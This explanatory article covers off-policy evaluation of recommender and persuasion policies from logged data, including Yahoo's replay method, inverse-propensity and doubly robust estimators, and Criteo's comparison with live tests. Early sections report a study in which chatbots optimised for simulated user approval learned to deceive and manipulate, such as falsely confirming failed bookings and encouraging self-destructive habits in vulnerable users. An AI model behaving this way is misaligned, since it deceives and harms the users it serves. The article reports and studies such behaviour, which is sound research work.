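# Evaluating recommender and persuasion policies on logged user interactions instead of new human trials

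## What it means to score a policy on old logs

Off-policy evaluation uses only the records of an earlier decision rule to estimate how a new one would perform. Web companies use it to compare recommender systems, advertising systems and search rankings before any user sees them, and researchers have applied the same methods to medicine, education and, more recently, language models. A decision rule, or *policy*, takes the *context*, which is what the system knows at that moment about the user and the situation, and picks an *action*, such as an article to show, a song to play or a sentence to say.

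*Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) gives the example of a streaming service whose home page shows one prominent recommendation at each visit, such as a playlist, podcast or audiobook. Suppose the service's engineers have built a new recommender. They can try it on some users and count how many press play, or they can evaluate it using what the current recommender logged last month.

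Testing a policy on people can be harder to justify when the policy might deceive or harm them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots to win approval from users simulated by another language model. The chatbots learned manipulative tactics that nobody had asked for. One that handled travel bookings learned to tell users that a failed booking had gone through. Another, acting as a therapist, learned to encourage self-destructive habits in gullible users while treating everyone else properly, even when only 2% of users were gullible. The researchers considered the simulated feedback plausible for some minorities of real users, but not representative of the public. A team that wants to know whether real people would fall for these tactics can either expose people to a deceptive chatbot or estimate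 the effect from logs of earlier interactions.

### What a log row holds

The Japanese fashion retailer ZOZOTOWN has made one of its logs public. Saito, Matsutani and colleagues (2020) describe in *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* how they collected it over seven days in late November 2019. Each row contains features of the user (the *context*), such as age, gender and past clicks, scrambled to protect privacy. It also contains the item displayed and its position on the page (the *action*), the probability with which the system had picked that item (the *propensity*), and whether the user clicked (the *reward*).

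The *logging policy* is the policy that was running while the data were collected. ZOZOTOWN ran two, choosing between them at random for each impression. One picked items uniformly at random. The other, a standard bandit algorithm called Bernoulli Thompson sampling, favoured items with a good record of clicks while still trying the rest. In the campaign that covered all kinds of clothing, users clicked on 0.35% of the random policy's roughly 1.4 million impressions and 0.50% of the algorithm's roughly 12.2 million. A shop doesn't need to store propensities to sell clothes, but they are useful for evaluation because they show how heavily the log over-represents each action, which lets an analyst reweight the rewards.

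The row records only the user's response to the item she was shown, though the campaign had 80 to choose from. If she saw a grey coat in a given position, the log doesn't show what she would have done with a red one there. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2011) describes the same gap in the logs of Yahoo's front page and calls such data "partial-label". In ordinary machine learning, a photograph labelled "cat" can be used to score any classifier, whatever it answers, but a row from a news log gives direct evidence only about a policy that would have shown the same article.

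Better record-keeping solves only part of this problem. *Navigating the Evaluation Funnel to Optimize Iteration Speed for Recommender Systems* (2024) recommends logging every feature of the user, the query and the candidate items, so that engineers can rerun any model later and reconstruct what each user would have seen. This is useful and exposes no one to the new system, but it doesn't show how users would have responded.

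An analyst cannot score a new policy simply by averaging the logged responses. McInerney, Brost and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Slate Recommendations with Sequential Reward Interactions*, imagine a music log in which pop recommendations earn the highest average reward. If the old system recommended pop mainly to younger listeners, who use the service more whatever the genre, a new policy that recommends pop to everybody would earn less than that average suggests.

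### The quantity to estimate

The formal version of this problem is the *contextual bandit*, named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A gambler facing K machines learns only what the chosen machine pays. In Li and colleagues' formulation, each round begins with a random draw of a context x and a payoff for each of the K actions, r₁ to r_K. The policy takes x as input, chooses an action a, and receives r_a. The model also defines the other K − 1 payoffs, but nobody observes them.

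The setting assumes that the rounds are independent draws from one fixed distribution, so what the system shows a visitor today does not affect their tastes or responses tomorrow. This may be a tolerable simplification for clicks on news. *On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric* (Jeunen, Potapov and Ustimenko, 2024) makes a similar assumption for social media feeds, acknowledging that such assumptions are flawed and adopting them as a starting point.

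Within this setting a policy π has a single number attached to it, its value:

V(π) = E[r], when π chooses the actions.

The expectation averages over the contexts that occur, the actions π picks in each context, and the rewards users give to those actions.

V(π) = Σₓ p(x) Σₐ π(a|x) q(x,a)

Here p(x) is how often context x occurs, π(a|x) is the probability that the policy takes action a in that context, and q(x,a) is the average reward when it does. The designer controls only π, while p and q depend on the users. An action can be more than a single item. *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation* (Jeunen, 2026) uses the same notation for whole rankings and for the sequences of words that a language model produces.

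In an invented example, a home page recommends either a news podcast or a playlist, and half its visits come in the morning and half in the evening. In the morning, 30% of users would play the podcast and 10% the playlist; in the evening, 5% would play the podcast and 20% the playlist. A policy that always recommends the playlist has a value of ½ × 0.10 + ½ × 0.20 = 0.15. A policy that recommends the podcast in the morning and the playlist in the evening has a value of 0.25.

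Now suppose the playlist policy has been running for a year, and the other one is the *target policy*, whose value the engineers want to estimate. The log contains no morning responses to the podcast, however long it grows, so the engineers can't tell from it whether 30% of people would have pressed play or only 3%. The podcast is outside the logging policy's *support*, the set of actions that policy had some chance of taking in a given context. If the old system had shown the podcast on one morning visit in ten, the log would contain some evidence. The usual requirement is that, in each context, the logging policy gives a non-zero probability to every action the target policy might take.

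### Why not simply run the trial

The direct way to estimate V(π) is a *live trial*, an experiment that exposes new users to the target policy. It is usually an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the new policy or the old one. The groups then differ systematically only in the policy they get, so the difference in their average rewards is an unbiased estimate of the difference in the policies' values. Jeunen calls such experiments the gold standard, but also notoriously expensive.

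The test needs heavy traffic or a long run because most changes to a mature system have small effects, while clicks and viewing times vary a lot from person to person. At ZOZOTOWN's click rates, for example, reliably detecting a rise from 0.50% to 0.51% takes roughly eight million impressions in each group, according to the standard sample-size formula. A single comparison between two policies would therefore use more than a week of the campaign's entire traffic.

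Live tests also require engineering work and time. As Jeunen and colleagues point out, a promising prototype has to reach production quality before a team can test it on users, and the team then waits days or weeks for a significant result. McInerney and colleagues put the wait at weeks or months. Li and colleagues add that online metrics drift over time, which makes a live comparison hard to repeat. A log stays the same, and a team can evaluate fifty candidates on it in an afternoon and save the live test for the best two or three.

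Finally, a live trial can harm its participants. For a home page the harm is usually slight, such as a few weeks of dull playlists. For an influence strategy, the harm may be the effect being tested, which limits what a trial can ethically measure. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports trials of this kind, run at Google DeepMind with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked about policy, finance or health with a model that had a covert goal, while others read information cards. The researchers considered it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment, so they measured changes in belief and small commitments, some involving money, and debriefed everyone afterwards. The design is careful, but it tests a milder form of the manipulation that people worry about.

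### Three questions a live trial can answer

"How well does the policy do?" is really several questions, and live trials of different designs answer different ones.

When each log row contains both the action and its reward, V(π) measures people's immediate responses, such as whether they click an item or play a podcast. Most A/B tests report these responses too.

People can respond quite differently to long exposure than to short exposure. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on almost 35 million listeners to Pandora, the internet radio service. Between June 2014 and April 2016, the company gave nine groups of listeners different amounts of advertising, with the heaviest load more than twice the lightest, and kept each person in the same group throughout. Over the 21 months, listeners were three times as sensitive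 to the amount of advertising as a month-long experiment would have suggested. The shorter experiment would have correctly measured the response over one month, but people needed more time to notice the extra ads and gradually change their habits.

Exposure can change users' behaviour without changing their preferences. A Pandora user may listen less but have exactly the same taste in music and the same dislike of advertisements as before. Some cases are borderline because the users' own propensity to respond changes. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) studied "ads blindness" on Google's search pages, where people who had seen poor advertisements became less inclined to click on advertisements in general.

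*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a seven-week trial on the social network X that measured such a change directly. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned American users to the platform's algorithmic feed or to a chronological one, and 4,965 of them completed surveys before and after. Among those who had been reading the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current politics in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. Partisanship and hostility between parties did not change. These estimates come from only about 1,200 people, and the confidence interval on the index runs from 0.04 to 0.21.

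Users who switched the other way, from the algorithm to the chronological feed, showed no comparable change in attitudes. The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activist accounts, which they kept following after it was switched off. An experiment that only switches the algorithm off, like an earlier one on Facebook and Instagram, can therefore find no effect even if the algorithm has already changed users' attitudes. The results of such experiments depend heavily on what participants had been exposed to before the trial began.

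### Preference shift and manipulation

A *preference shift* is a change, caused by the policy, in what a user wants or responds to. Because people also change for other reasons, identifying a shift requires a comparison with what the same person would have come to want under another policy, or under none. A before-and-after comparison does not provide this. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, stress that many shifts are harmless or welcome. They add that the usual engagement measures do not account for shifts, so a system that completely overwrote a user's preferences would still score well if the user stayed engaged. A system that maximises long-run engagement therefore has an incentive to encourage preferences that are easier to satisfy.

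*Manipulation* is harder to define. Akbulut and colleagues treat it as persuasion that bypasses a person's capacity to reason, by exploiting biases or misrepresenting the facts, whereas rational persuasion offers evidence and lets the person weigh it. They hold that the process of manipulation is always harmful, even when it fails, and that its outcome may cause further harm. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where these cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

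Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts most accounts into three families, which see manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Each family has cases it does not fit well. For example, most people find nagging plainly manipulative, though it involves nothing hidden and no trickery. Some philosophers count an influence as manipulative if it meets any one of the accounts, and some doubt that a definition is possible. For AI systems, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, found that definitions vary along four axes: whether the system has an incentive to influence people, whether it can be said to intend the influence, how covert the influence is, and whether it does harm. They found no consensus on how to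 combine these axes.

Preference shift and manipulation can also occur separately. If a listener grows to love jazz because a service openly kept recommending it, their preferences have shifted, but few people would call that manipulation. The booking chatbot that lies about a failed reservation manipulates its user, who still wants the same flight but now believes something false. The choice of definition can also change how a system is judged. Akbulut and colleagues counted how often a model used manipulative cues and separately measured how far people's beliefs and behaviour moved. They found that the frequency of cues did not consistently predict the size of the change.

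## Replay on randomly served news, 2010–2012

In 2009 the Today Module was the most prominent panel on Yahoo's front page, and its main slot showed one news article with a large picture and a summary. Editors refreshed a pool of candidate articles hourly, and software picked one for each visit. In contextual bandit terms, each article in the pool was an action, and a click earned a reward of 1.

Yahoo's engineers already had reason to distrust ordinary logs, because comparisons on data logged under the editors' choices correlated poorly with live results. *Online Models for Content Optimization*, by Agarwal, Chen and colleagues, describes a month of live tests, on what appears to be the same panel, that compared three statistical models with the editors' manual choices. All three models raised click rates by roughly 30% to 60%. Two of them used the visitor's characteristics and predicted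 past clicks better than the third, which did not use them, but they did no better than the third on live traffic.

The usual alternative was a simulator. An engineer fits a model to the log to estimate how likely each kind of visitor is to click on each article, then runs the new policy against the model instead of people. The simulator can supply a response to any article, including ones the visitor never saw, but that response is only an estimate. Li and colleagues objected that simulators take a lot of work to build and that errors in the model carry over into the evaluation. For example, if interest in sport falls steadily with age in the model but not in reality, policies built on the same mistake will score too well.

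Replay uses only responses that real visitors gave. In *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010), Li, Chu and colleagues sketched the method and used it to test a new algorithm. Li and colleagues published a fuller study in 2011, with more theory and a comparison against live traffic. They acknowledged that replay can be seen as a special case of "exploration scavenging", a technique one of them, John Langford, had published with two other researchers in 2008.

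### The algorithm

Replay needs a log in which the system chose every article uniformly at random from the pool. Yahoo produced one by serving random articles to a share of its traffic, which it called the random bucket. The evaluation then goes through the log in order:

1. Read the next event, which consists of the context, the article shown and whether the visitor clicked.
2. Give the target policy the context alone and ask which article it would show.
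3. If it picks the article in the log, keep the event. Add the click or non-click to the policy's score, and add the whole event to the history from which the policy can learn.
4. If it picks any other article, discard the event and leave the policy exactly as it was.

The policy's estimated value is the number of clicks on kept events divided by the number of kept events. The procedure works for a fixed policy and for a learning algorithm, which changes its choices as clicks come in. A learning algorithm updates only on kept events, just as on a live site it would receive responses only to the articles it had shown.

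### Why the log has to be random

Suppose the pool holds K articles. Whatever the visitor's context, and whichever article the target policy picks, the random logging policy showed that same article with probability 1/K. The chance that a given event in the log has context x, matches the target policy's choice a, and carries reward r is therefore

p(x) × π(a|x) × 1/K × p(r|x,a)

where p(r|x,a) is the chance that a visitor in context x responds to article a with reward r. The factor 1/K is the same for every context and article, so it cancels when the analyst looks only at kept events. What remains, p(x) π(a|x) p(r|x,a), is the probability of the same event on a live site running the target policy.

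For a learning algorithm, π also depends on past events, and Li and colleagues proved the result by induction in their 2010 paper. The first kept event has the same distribution as the first live event, so the algorithm's state after it also has the same distribution as in a live run. The same reasoning applies to each later event. If visits are independent draws from one fixed distribution, every possible history of T events is as likely under replay as in a live run. The average reward over T kept events is therefore an unbiased estimate of the algorithm's average reward over T live visits.

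Replay gives a biased estimate when the old system showed some items more often than others. In the invented home page from the previous section, the target policy recommends the podcast in the morning and the playlist in the evening, and its true value is 0.25. If the old system recommended the podcast on 90% of visits at all hours, replay would keep 90% of the morning events but only 10% of the evening ones. The kept events would average 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.29, because most of them would come from the morning, when people press play more often. If the old system had shown both items equally often, replay would keep half of the morning events and half of the evening ones, and the average would be 0.25.

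The same distortion appears in *Budget-Constrained Causal Bandits* (2026), which uses replay to compare methods for deciding which users should receive advertising. Its data come from a randomised trial by the advertising company Criteo, which assigned 85% of users to the advertising and 15% to a control group. One of the methods, Thompson sampling, chose to advertise in 53% of its decisions, but advertising made up 85% of the decisions that replay kept. The paper describes replay as unbiased here because the assignment was random, but the proof also requires equal probabilities or a correction for unequal ones. Li and colleagues mention one such correction, which balances the matching events by discarding some of them, leaving even less data. The inverse-propensity estimators in the next section weight the matching events instead of discarding them.

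### The price in data

Since replay keeps one event in K on average, collecting T usable events takes a log of about KT. With 20 articles in the pool, 95% of the log goes unused. For a fixed policy and a log of L events, Li and colleagues proved that the error of the estimate is, with high probability, of order

√(Kg/L)

where g is the policy's true click rate. This is close to the ordinary sampling error of a percentage. A log of L events leaves about L/K after replay, and the standard error of a small click rate g measured on n visits is roughly √(g/n). Substituting L/K for n gives the bound. Replay is about as precise as a live test on a K-th of the traffic.

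Yahoo kept its real click rates secret, but if the rate was 5%, then with 20 articles and 40 million logged events, the estimated click rate would have a standard error of about 0.016 percentage points. That is small enough to detect most differences that matter. Halving the error would take four times as many events, and doubling the number of articles would take twice as many events for the same precision.

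Replay works much less well for a shop with more items and fewer clicks. On the log of ZOZOTOWN's random policy, which chose among 80 items, replay would keep only about 17,000 of the 1.4 million impressions. These would include about 60 clicks, too few to tell most competing policies apart. For a policy that picks whole rankings or writes sentences, the number of possible actions, K, is so large that almost none of its choices would match the log.

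### Algorithms that learn

The error bound covers only fixed policies. For learning algorithms, replay is still right on average over many runs, but Li and colleagues give an example in which the estimate from a single run never approaches the expected reward. One action always gives a reward of 1, the other always gives 0, and the context is a coin flip. The algorithm picks the first action forever if the first flip is heads, and the second forever if it is tails. Its expected reward per round is 0.5, but any single run returns either 1 or 0, so the estimate is off by 0.5 no matter how many events are used.

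A single live test of this algorithm would fail in the same way, so the problem isn't specific to replay. But the example shows that one run is unreliable for some algorithms, however long the log is. The remedy is to repeat the evaluation on different samples and average the results.

Replay estimates seem to be more stable for practical algorithms. Li and colleagues ran three algorithms 100 times each, every time on a random half of more than four million visits from 1 May 2009. The simplest, ε-greedy, shows the most popular article most of the time and a random one otherwise. Its estimated click rate had a standard deviation of 2.4% of the mean. The standard deviation was below 1.5% of the mean for both UCB, which gives extra chances to articles whose click rate is still uncertain, and LinUCB, a version that also uses the visitor's characteristics. All 300 runs used the same day's traffic,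 so these figures leave out variation from one day to the next.

*Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (Nicol, Mary and Preux, 2014) identified a more serious problem. A replayed algorithm learns only from the events it keeps, so with K articles in the pool, time effectively runs K times too fast. If there are 20 articles and one stays up for 20 hours, the algorithm gets only as much data to learn from as it would in one hour of the same traffic on a live site. Collecting a longer log doesn't help, because the later events concern different articles. Replay's guarantee still holds for T kept events when nothing changes over time, but a news site's operators want to know how the algorithm would do over all the visits that arrive before the news changes.

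This favours algorithms that quickly learn something crude over ones that slowly learn something better. Nicol and colleagues think it is the most likely reason why a UCB-like algorithm that ignored the visitor won a public challenge scored by replay on Yahoo's data. Their method resamples events from the log to make one K times as long, adds a little noise to the contexts so that the algorithm doesn't overfit to the duplicates, and then replays the result. On simulated data, its estimates were much closer to the true performance, but they are not exactly unbiased, and the method assumes that nothing changes within each stretch of the log.

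### Comparison with live traffic

The mathematics behind replay assumes that visits are independent and the set of articles is fixed, but neither is true of a real news site. Li and colleagues therefore checked replay against live results from Yahoo's front page.

The simpler check used a policy that was already running. Between 1 and 10 November 2009, one group of visitors saw whichever article had the highest estimated click rate, with the estimates updated every five minutes. Over the same period, the random bucket recorded about 40 million events, with about 20 articles available at any moment. The researchers recorded which article the live policy favoured in each five-minute interval and replayed those choices on the random bucket's log. The replayed click rates were very close to the live ones, both for the whole policy each day and for individual articles with more than 20,000 live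 views. The error shrank roughly as one over the square root of the number of kept events, as the theory predicts.

The researchers then tested three models that kept learning. The first showed everybody the most popular article. The second divided visitors into 18 groups by age and gender and showed each group the article most popular within it. The third used a fuller set of characteristics to predict each visitor's chance of clicking on each article. Each model served a different set of live visitors, with two to three million views a day. All three learned from the clicks of a separate set of visitors who saw random articles, and the replay used the log from those same visitors. The test is therefore less informative about algorithms that have to learn from the consequences of their own choices.

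Replay could not be expected to match these models' live click rates, because Yahoo applied business rules that the logs did not record. For example, editors might force an article into the main slot for a few hours, regardless of which one the model selected. The researchers' unpublished analysis suggested that these rules changed every model's live click rate by about the same factor on any given day. If the rules reduced every model's clicks by 10% one day, the replayed rate divided by the live rate should be about 1.11 for all of them. The next day it might be 1.05, again for all of them. So the researchers computed this ratio for two models each day and checked whether the ratios agreed.

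| Models compared | Period | Slope of the fitted line | Standard deviation of residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular overall and most popular by group | 3–18 May 2009 (16 days) | 1.019 | 0.056 |
| Most popular overall and individual prediction | 22 May–8 June 2010 (18 days) | 1.113 | 0.075 |

If replay treated both models in a pair equally, the points would lie on a line through the origin with a slope of 1. The simpler pair comes close to this. For the more personalised model, a slope of 1.113 on a line through the origin would mean that replay inflated one model's result by about 11% relative to the other's. Li and colleagues attributed the remaining differences to the business rules and to technical faults, such as delays in updating the models, and concluded that replay preserves the models' relative performance.

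That conclusion is safer for large differences than for small ones. In 2010, Li and colleagues replayed about 36 million events from one week in May 2009 and found that LinUCB would earn 12.5% more clicks than ε-greedy. An error of 11% would be almost as large as that improvement. Comparing ratios also cannot validate the absolute click rates, because a fault in replay that shifted all the models together would be mistaken for the effect of a business rule.

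Even so, this was unusually good evidence for an offline method, and anyone could repeat the procedure on the same log. In *An Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual Bandit Algorithms with Generalized Linear Models*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2012) urged researchers to make replay standard practice for comparing bandit algorithms, and Yahoo released a log for the purpose. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) still uses the method, replaying uniformly logged data to compare different definitions of the reward.

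### Repeated views of the same article

The November comparison worked only after a correction. In the live group, the winning article usually kept its place for some time, so returning visitors to the front page saw it repeatedly. Visitors in the random bucket usually saw a different article each time. Li and colleagues reasoned that repeated views make people less likely to click on an article, which would lower the live click rate but hardly affect the replayed one. They recognised that this effect violates the independence assumption behind their theorem.

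The researchers' solution was to count a person's consecutive views of the same article as one distinct view. If someone opens the front page six times in an afternoon, sees the same article each time, and clicks on it the last time, the ordinary click rate is one in six, but the distinct-view rate is one in one. The researchers argued that, with this change, the live and replayed rates both measure how people respond to the winning articles over a whole session.

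This is a reasonable way to compare how appealing the articles are, but the two rates measure slightly different things. The live visitor had six chances to click within what counts as one view, while a visitor in the random bucket typically had one. Agarwal and colleagues observed that many clicks come after the first page view, partly because people overlook an article and notice it later. The distinct-view rate could therefore have been higher than the replayed one. The two rates were close in November 2009, which is a useful finding about that site, but the theorem does not guarantee the same result elsewhere.

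Counting distinct views also removes an effect of the policy from the score. A policy that leaves one article up all afternoon causes clicks to fall as users see it again, and a policy that rotates three equally good articles avoids some of that fall. The two can still score the same, even if the rotating policy earns more clicks per visit. The effect may be large. In *User Fatigue in Online News Recommendation*, Ma, Liu and Shen (2016) studied a million users of Bing's news panel and found that click rates dropped quickly with each repeated view, most steeply among the people who clicked most.

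Yahoo's engineers had to decide how to handle readers' fatigue from repeated exposure to an article. *Spatio-Temporal Models for Estimating Click-through Rate* (2009) introduced the algorithm behind the live policy of November 2009, and that algorithm adjusted its estimates for this fatigue. The system Agarwal and colleagues describe stopped showing people an article 60 minutes after they first saw it. The engineers could not have used replay with distinct views to find out whether 30 minutes would have worked better.

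Going back to ordinary click counts would not have solved the problem, because the random log contains so few repeats. With 20 articles, the chance that a user's next five visits all show the article they have just seen is one in 3.2 million. Even if every user in the random bucket had visited often enough, the expected number of such runs in its 40 million events would be only about a dozen.

Li and colleagues also noted that a person's earlier visits to a site can affect their behavior on later ones, but they set this problem aside. It goes beyond boredom with a single article. Someone may become more or less likely to look at the main slot depending on whether the stories there were good or dull in the past week. Replay cannot capture this effect because every event it keeps comes from a person who was shown random articles on earlier visits. The chance that a person's previous ten visits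 all matched the target policy is about one in ten trillion. The replayed click rate therefore measures how people used to random articles respond to the policy's next choice, and people who have seen the policy's choices for a month may respond differently. Estimators designed for whole sequences of visits try to estimate that longer-term response.

The score also doesn't measure how a policy affects the number of visits. It counts clicks per visit, using visits logged while the site was showing random articles. If a policy filled the main slot with celebrity gossip, and many readers clicked on it for a week and then stopped coming, its replayed click rate would still be high.

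## Inverse-propensity estimators and their tests against live results, from 2010

Replay needs a log in which the old system showed every item equally often, and few companies want to serve random items to many of their users. The inverse-propensity estimator also works on uneven logs, provided the old system recorded its probability of showing each item it chose. The estimator multiplies each logged reward by an *importance weight*, which is the probability that the new system (the target policy) would show the item, divided by the probability that the old system (the logging policy) would. If the old system showed an item a tenth as often as the new one would, each click on it counts ten times.

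The idea is older than the web. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published it in 1952 for surveys that sample some people more heavily than others. Web researchers usually call it inverse propensity scoring, or IPS. For a log of n rows, with π₀ as the logging policy and π as the target policy, the estimate is

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ × π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ|xᵢ)

### Why the weights work

A row with context x and action a turns up in the log with probability p(x) π₀(a|x), and its average reward is q(x,a). The expected value of the estimate is therefore

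E[V̂] = Σₓ p(x) Σₐ π₀(a|x) × [π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)] × q(x,a)

= Σₓ p(x) Σₐ π(a|x) q(x,a) = V(π)

The logging probabilities cancel, leaving the definition of the target policy's value, but only if the recorded propensity is the probability with which the old system chose the action. The sum must also include every action the target policy might take. An action the old system had no chance of choosing never appears in the log, so the estimate leaves out whatever that action would earn.

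The other two assumptions concern the users. First, the proof assumes that the average reward of the logged rows with context x and action a is q(x,a), the average that any policy would get by showing a in that context. This is true only if nothing outside x influenced both the old system's choice and the user's response. Second, the proof uses the same p and q for the old system's users and the new system's users. If the new policy would attract different visitors, or change what they like, the estimate would still describe the old system's users.

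The weights correct replay's distortion on the invented home page, where the old system recommended the podcast on 90% of visits. Replay estimated 0.29 for a policy whose true value was 0.25. Weighting the matching podcast rows by 1/0.9 and the matching playlist rows by 1/0.1 gives ½ × 0.30 + ½ × 0.20 = 0.25.

### A worked example

Suppose a shop logs 1,000 impressions. The old system showed item A 800 times and got 40 clicks, and it showed item B 200 times and got 20 clicks. Its propensities were 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. The target policy would show B 90% of the time.

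Each click on A gets a weight of 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, and each click on B gets 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. The estimated click rate is (40 × 0.125 + 20 × 4.5)/1,000 = 0.095. A direct calculation gives the same result. A's click rate is 5% and B's is 10%, so the target policy's click rate should be 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.095.

When the reward is a click and all users share one context, the variance of the estimate is

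(1/n) [ Σₐ π(a)² q(a) / π₀(a) − V(π)² ]

With these numbers, the standard error is about 0.020. A live test of the target policy on 1,000 impressions would have a standard error of about 0.009, so the estimate from the log is as precise as a live test on roughly 217 impressions.

If the old system had shown B only 1% of the time, B's weight would rise to 90 and the standard error to 0.090, almost as large as the quantity being estimated. The log would contain about ten impressions of B and, on average, one click. In 37% of such logs, nobody clicks on B, and the estimate is about 0.005. Another 37% have one click, and the estimate is about right. In 18%, there are two clicks, and the estimate is about 0.185. The estimator is still unbiased, because these errors balance out over many logs, but the shop has only one. The shop would need about 20 times as much data to get back to a standard error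 of 0.020.

### Ways to reduce the variance, 2011–2015

Miroslav Dudík and two members of the team behind replay, John Langford and Lihong Li, introduced the *doubly robust* estimator to this setting in 2011. It combines the weights with a reward model r̂(x,a), fitted to past data, that predicts how likely each kind of user is to click on each item. Evaluating a policy with such a model alone is known as the *direct method*, and it has the weakness Li and colleagues saw in simulators: any mistake in the model goes straight into the result. The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's prediction and uses the log to correct it. Writing wᵢ for the importance weight of row i, the formula is

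V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ [ Σₐ π(a|xᵢ) r̂(xᵢ,a) + wᵢ (rᵢ − r̂(xᵢ,aᵢ)) ]

If the propensities are right, the weighted errors in the second term cancel the model's error on average, so the estimate is unbiased even when the model is poor. If the model is right, its errors average zero, so wrong weights don't bias the estimate.

The doubly robust estimator requires building a reward model, and the gain depends on how predictable the rewards are. In the example where B has a propensity of 0.01, a perfect model would reduce the standard error only from 0.090 to 0.085, because it would predict that a tenth of users click on B but not which ones. *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point about display advertising, where about one impression in a thousand gets a click and the doubly robust estimator is hardly better than plain IPS.

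*Clipping*, which Léon Bottou and colleagues proposed in 2013 in work on online advertising, puts a ceiling c on the weights:

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ min(wᵢ, c) rᵢ

Clipping the weights at 10 lowers the standard error in the example from 0.090 to 0.010, but it also lowers the average estimate from 0.095 to 0.015. The old system's click rate is about 0.05, so a policy that would nearly double that rate appears to cut it by more than two thirds. When rewards can't be negative, clipping can only lower the estimate, and it lowers it most for policies that favour items the old system rarely showed. As Gilotte and colleagues point out, a new policy is usually meant to improve on the old one, and the improvement ought to come from those items.

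*Self-normalisation* divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of rows:

V̂ = Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

Weights average 1 in expectation, but not necessarily in a particular log. If B came up 15 times instead of 10, the weights in the example would add up to about 1,450. If every user clicked on everything, plain IPS would report a click rate of 145%, while the self-normalised estimate would be 100%. Adith Swaminathan and Thorsten Joachims brought self-normalisation to learning from logs in 2015, though survey statisticians had long used it. Replay is a special case of the self-normalised estimator. On a uniform log with K items, a fixed policy that picks one item per context gives every match a weight of K and every other row a weight of zero, so the estimate reduces to clicks on matches divided by matches.

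Self-normalisation introduces a small bias, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and it does not remove the underlying shortage of data. In the example it reduces the standard error to about 0.085, the same as a perfect reward model. Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, showed that a different correction is at least as accurate on large logs. It subtracts a constant β from every reward before weighting and adds it back afterwards:

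V̂ = β + (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ (rᵢ − β)

The estimate is unbiased for any β fixed in advance. Jeunen and Gupta proved that, on large logs, self-normalisation behaves like this estimator with β equal to V(π), whereas the variance is lowest at β* = Cov(w, wr)/Var(w). In the example, β* is 0.100 and V(π) is 0.095, so the choice between them makes almost no difference. It matters more when the rows with the largest weights have unusual rewards. Jeunen and Gupta still consider self-normalisation a convenient default for very small logs.

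### Thirty-nine live tests at Criteo

Gilotte and colleagues worked at Criteo, which fills advertising banners with products chosen for each viewer. Each action is a ranked list, and six products out of a hundred can be ranked in about 858 billion ways. Two recommenders can easily give the same list such different probabilities that the weights become extremely large.

In one past live test, detecting an improvement of about 1% would have required a clipping ceiling below 100 to keep the variance low enough, but above 10²³ to guarantee a low enough bias. The guarantee is a worst-case bound, so the real bias might have been far smaller, but an analyst with only the log could not have known whether it was.

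Their solution was to clip the weights and then estimate what the clipping had removed. The simplest version combines clipping with self-normalisation, which in effect assumes that the removed part would have earned the same on average as the rest. In their example of how this goes wrong, a tenth of customers are registered and bring in 10 each, while the others bring in 1 each. A new policy raises the registered customers' figure to 12 and changes nothing for the others, so the average rises from 1.9 to 2.1. But the new policy differs from the old one mainly for registered customers, so clipping removes 30% of their weight and none of the others'. The estimate for the new policy is then 1.8, which wrongly puts it below the old policy's 1.9.

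Gilotte and colleagues proposed two remedies. One divides the log into groups of visits with similar predicted rewards and normalises within each group. The other calculates a separate correction for each visit by sampling lists from the new policy and measuring how much of their weight the ceiling would remove.

They then compared the estimators with 39 live A/B tests, covering a few hundred billion recommendations in total. For each test, they used logs from the control group, which had seen the production recommender, to estimate how many more clicks the new recommender would get. They treated the live result as the true answer. They set the ceiling at 100. They left out the unclipped estimators because their confidence intervals were too wide to support a decision either way. They also left out the doubly robust estimator, which has the same problem when unclipped and depends heavily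 on the reward model when clipped.

| Estimator | Correlation with live improvement | Predicted improvements that were real | Real improvements missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped | −0.15 ± 0.35 | 28% | 64% |
| Clipped, normalised over the whole log | 0.24 ± 0.18 | 47% | 33% |
| Clipped, normalised within groups | 0.36 ± 0.22 | 53% | 28% |
| Clipped, corrected for each visit | 0.49 ± 0.13 | 56% | 16% |

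The ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile across resamples of the tests. Plain clipping was useless because it underestimated every new policy. The best estimator's correlation of 0.49 means it accounted for about a quarter of the variation in live results. Some of the rest is noise in the live tests, which no offline method could predict.

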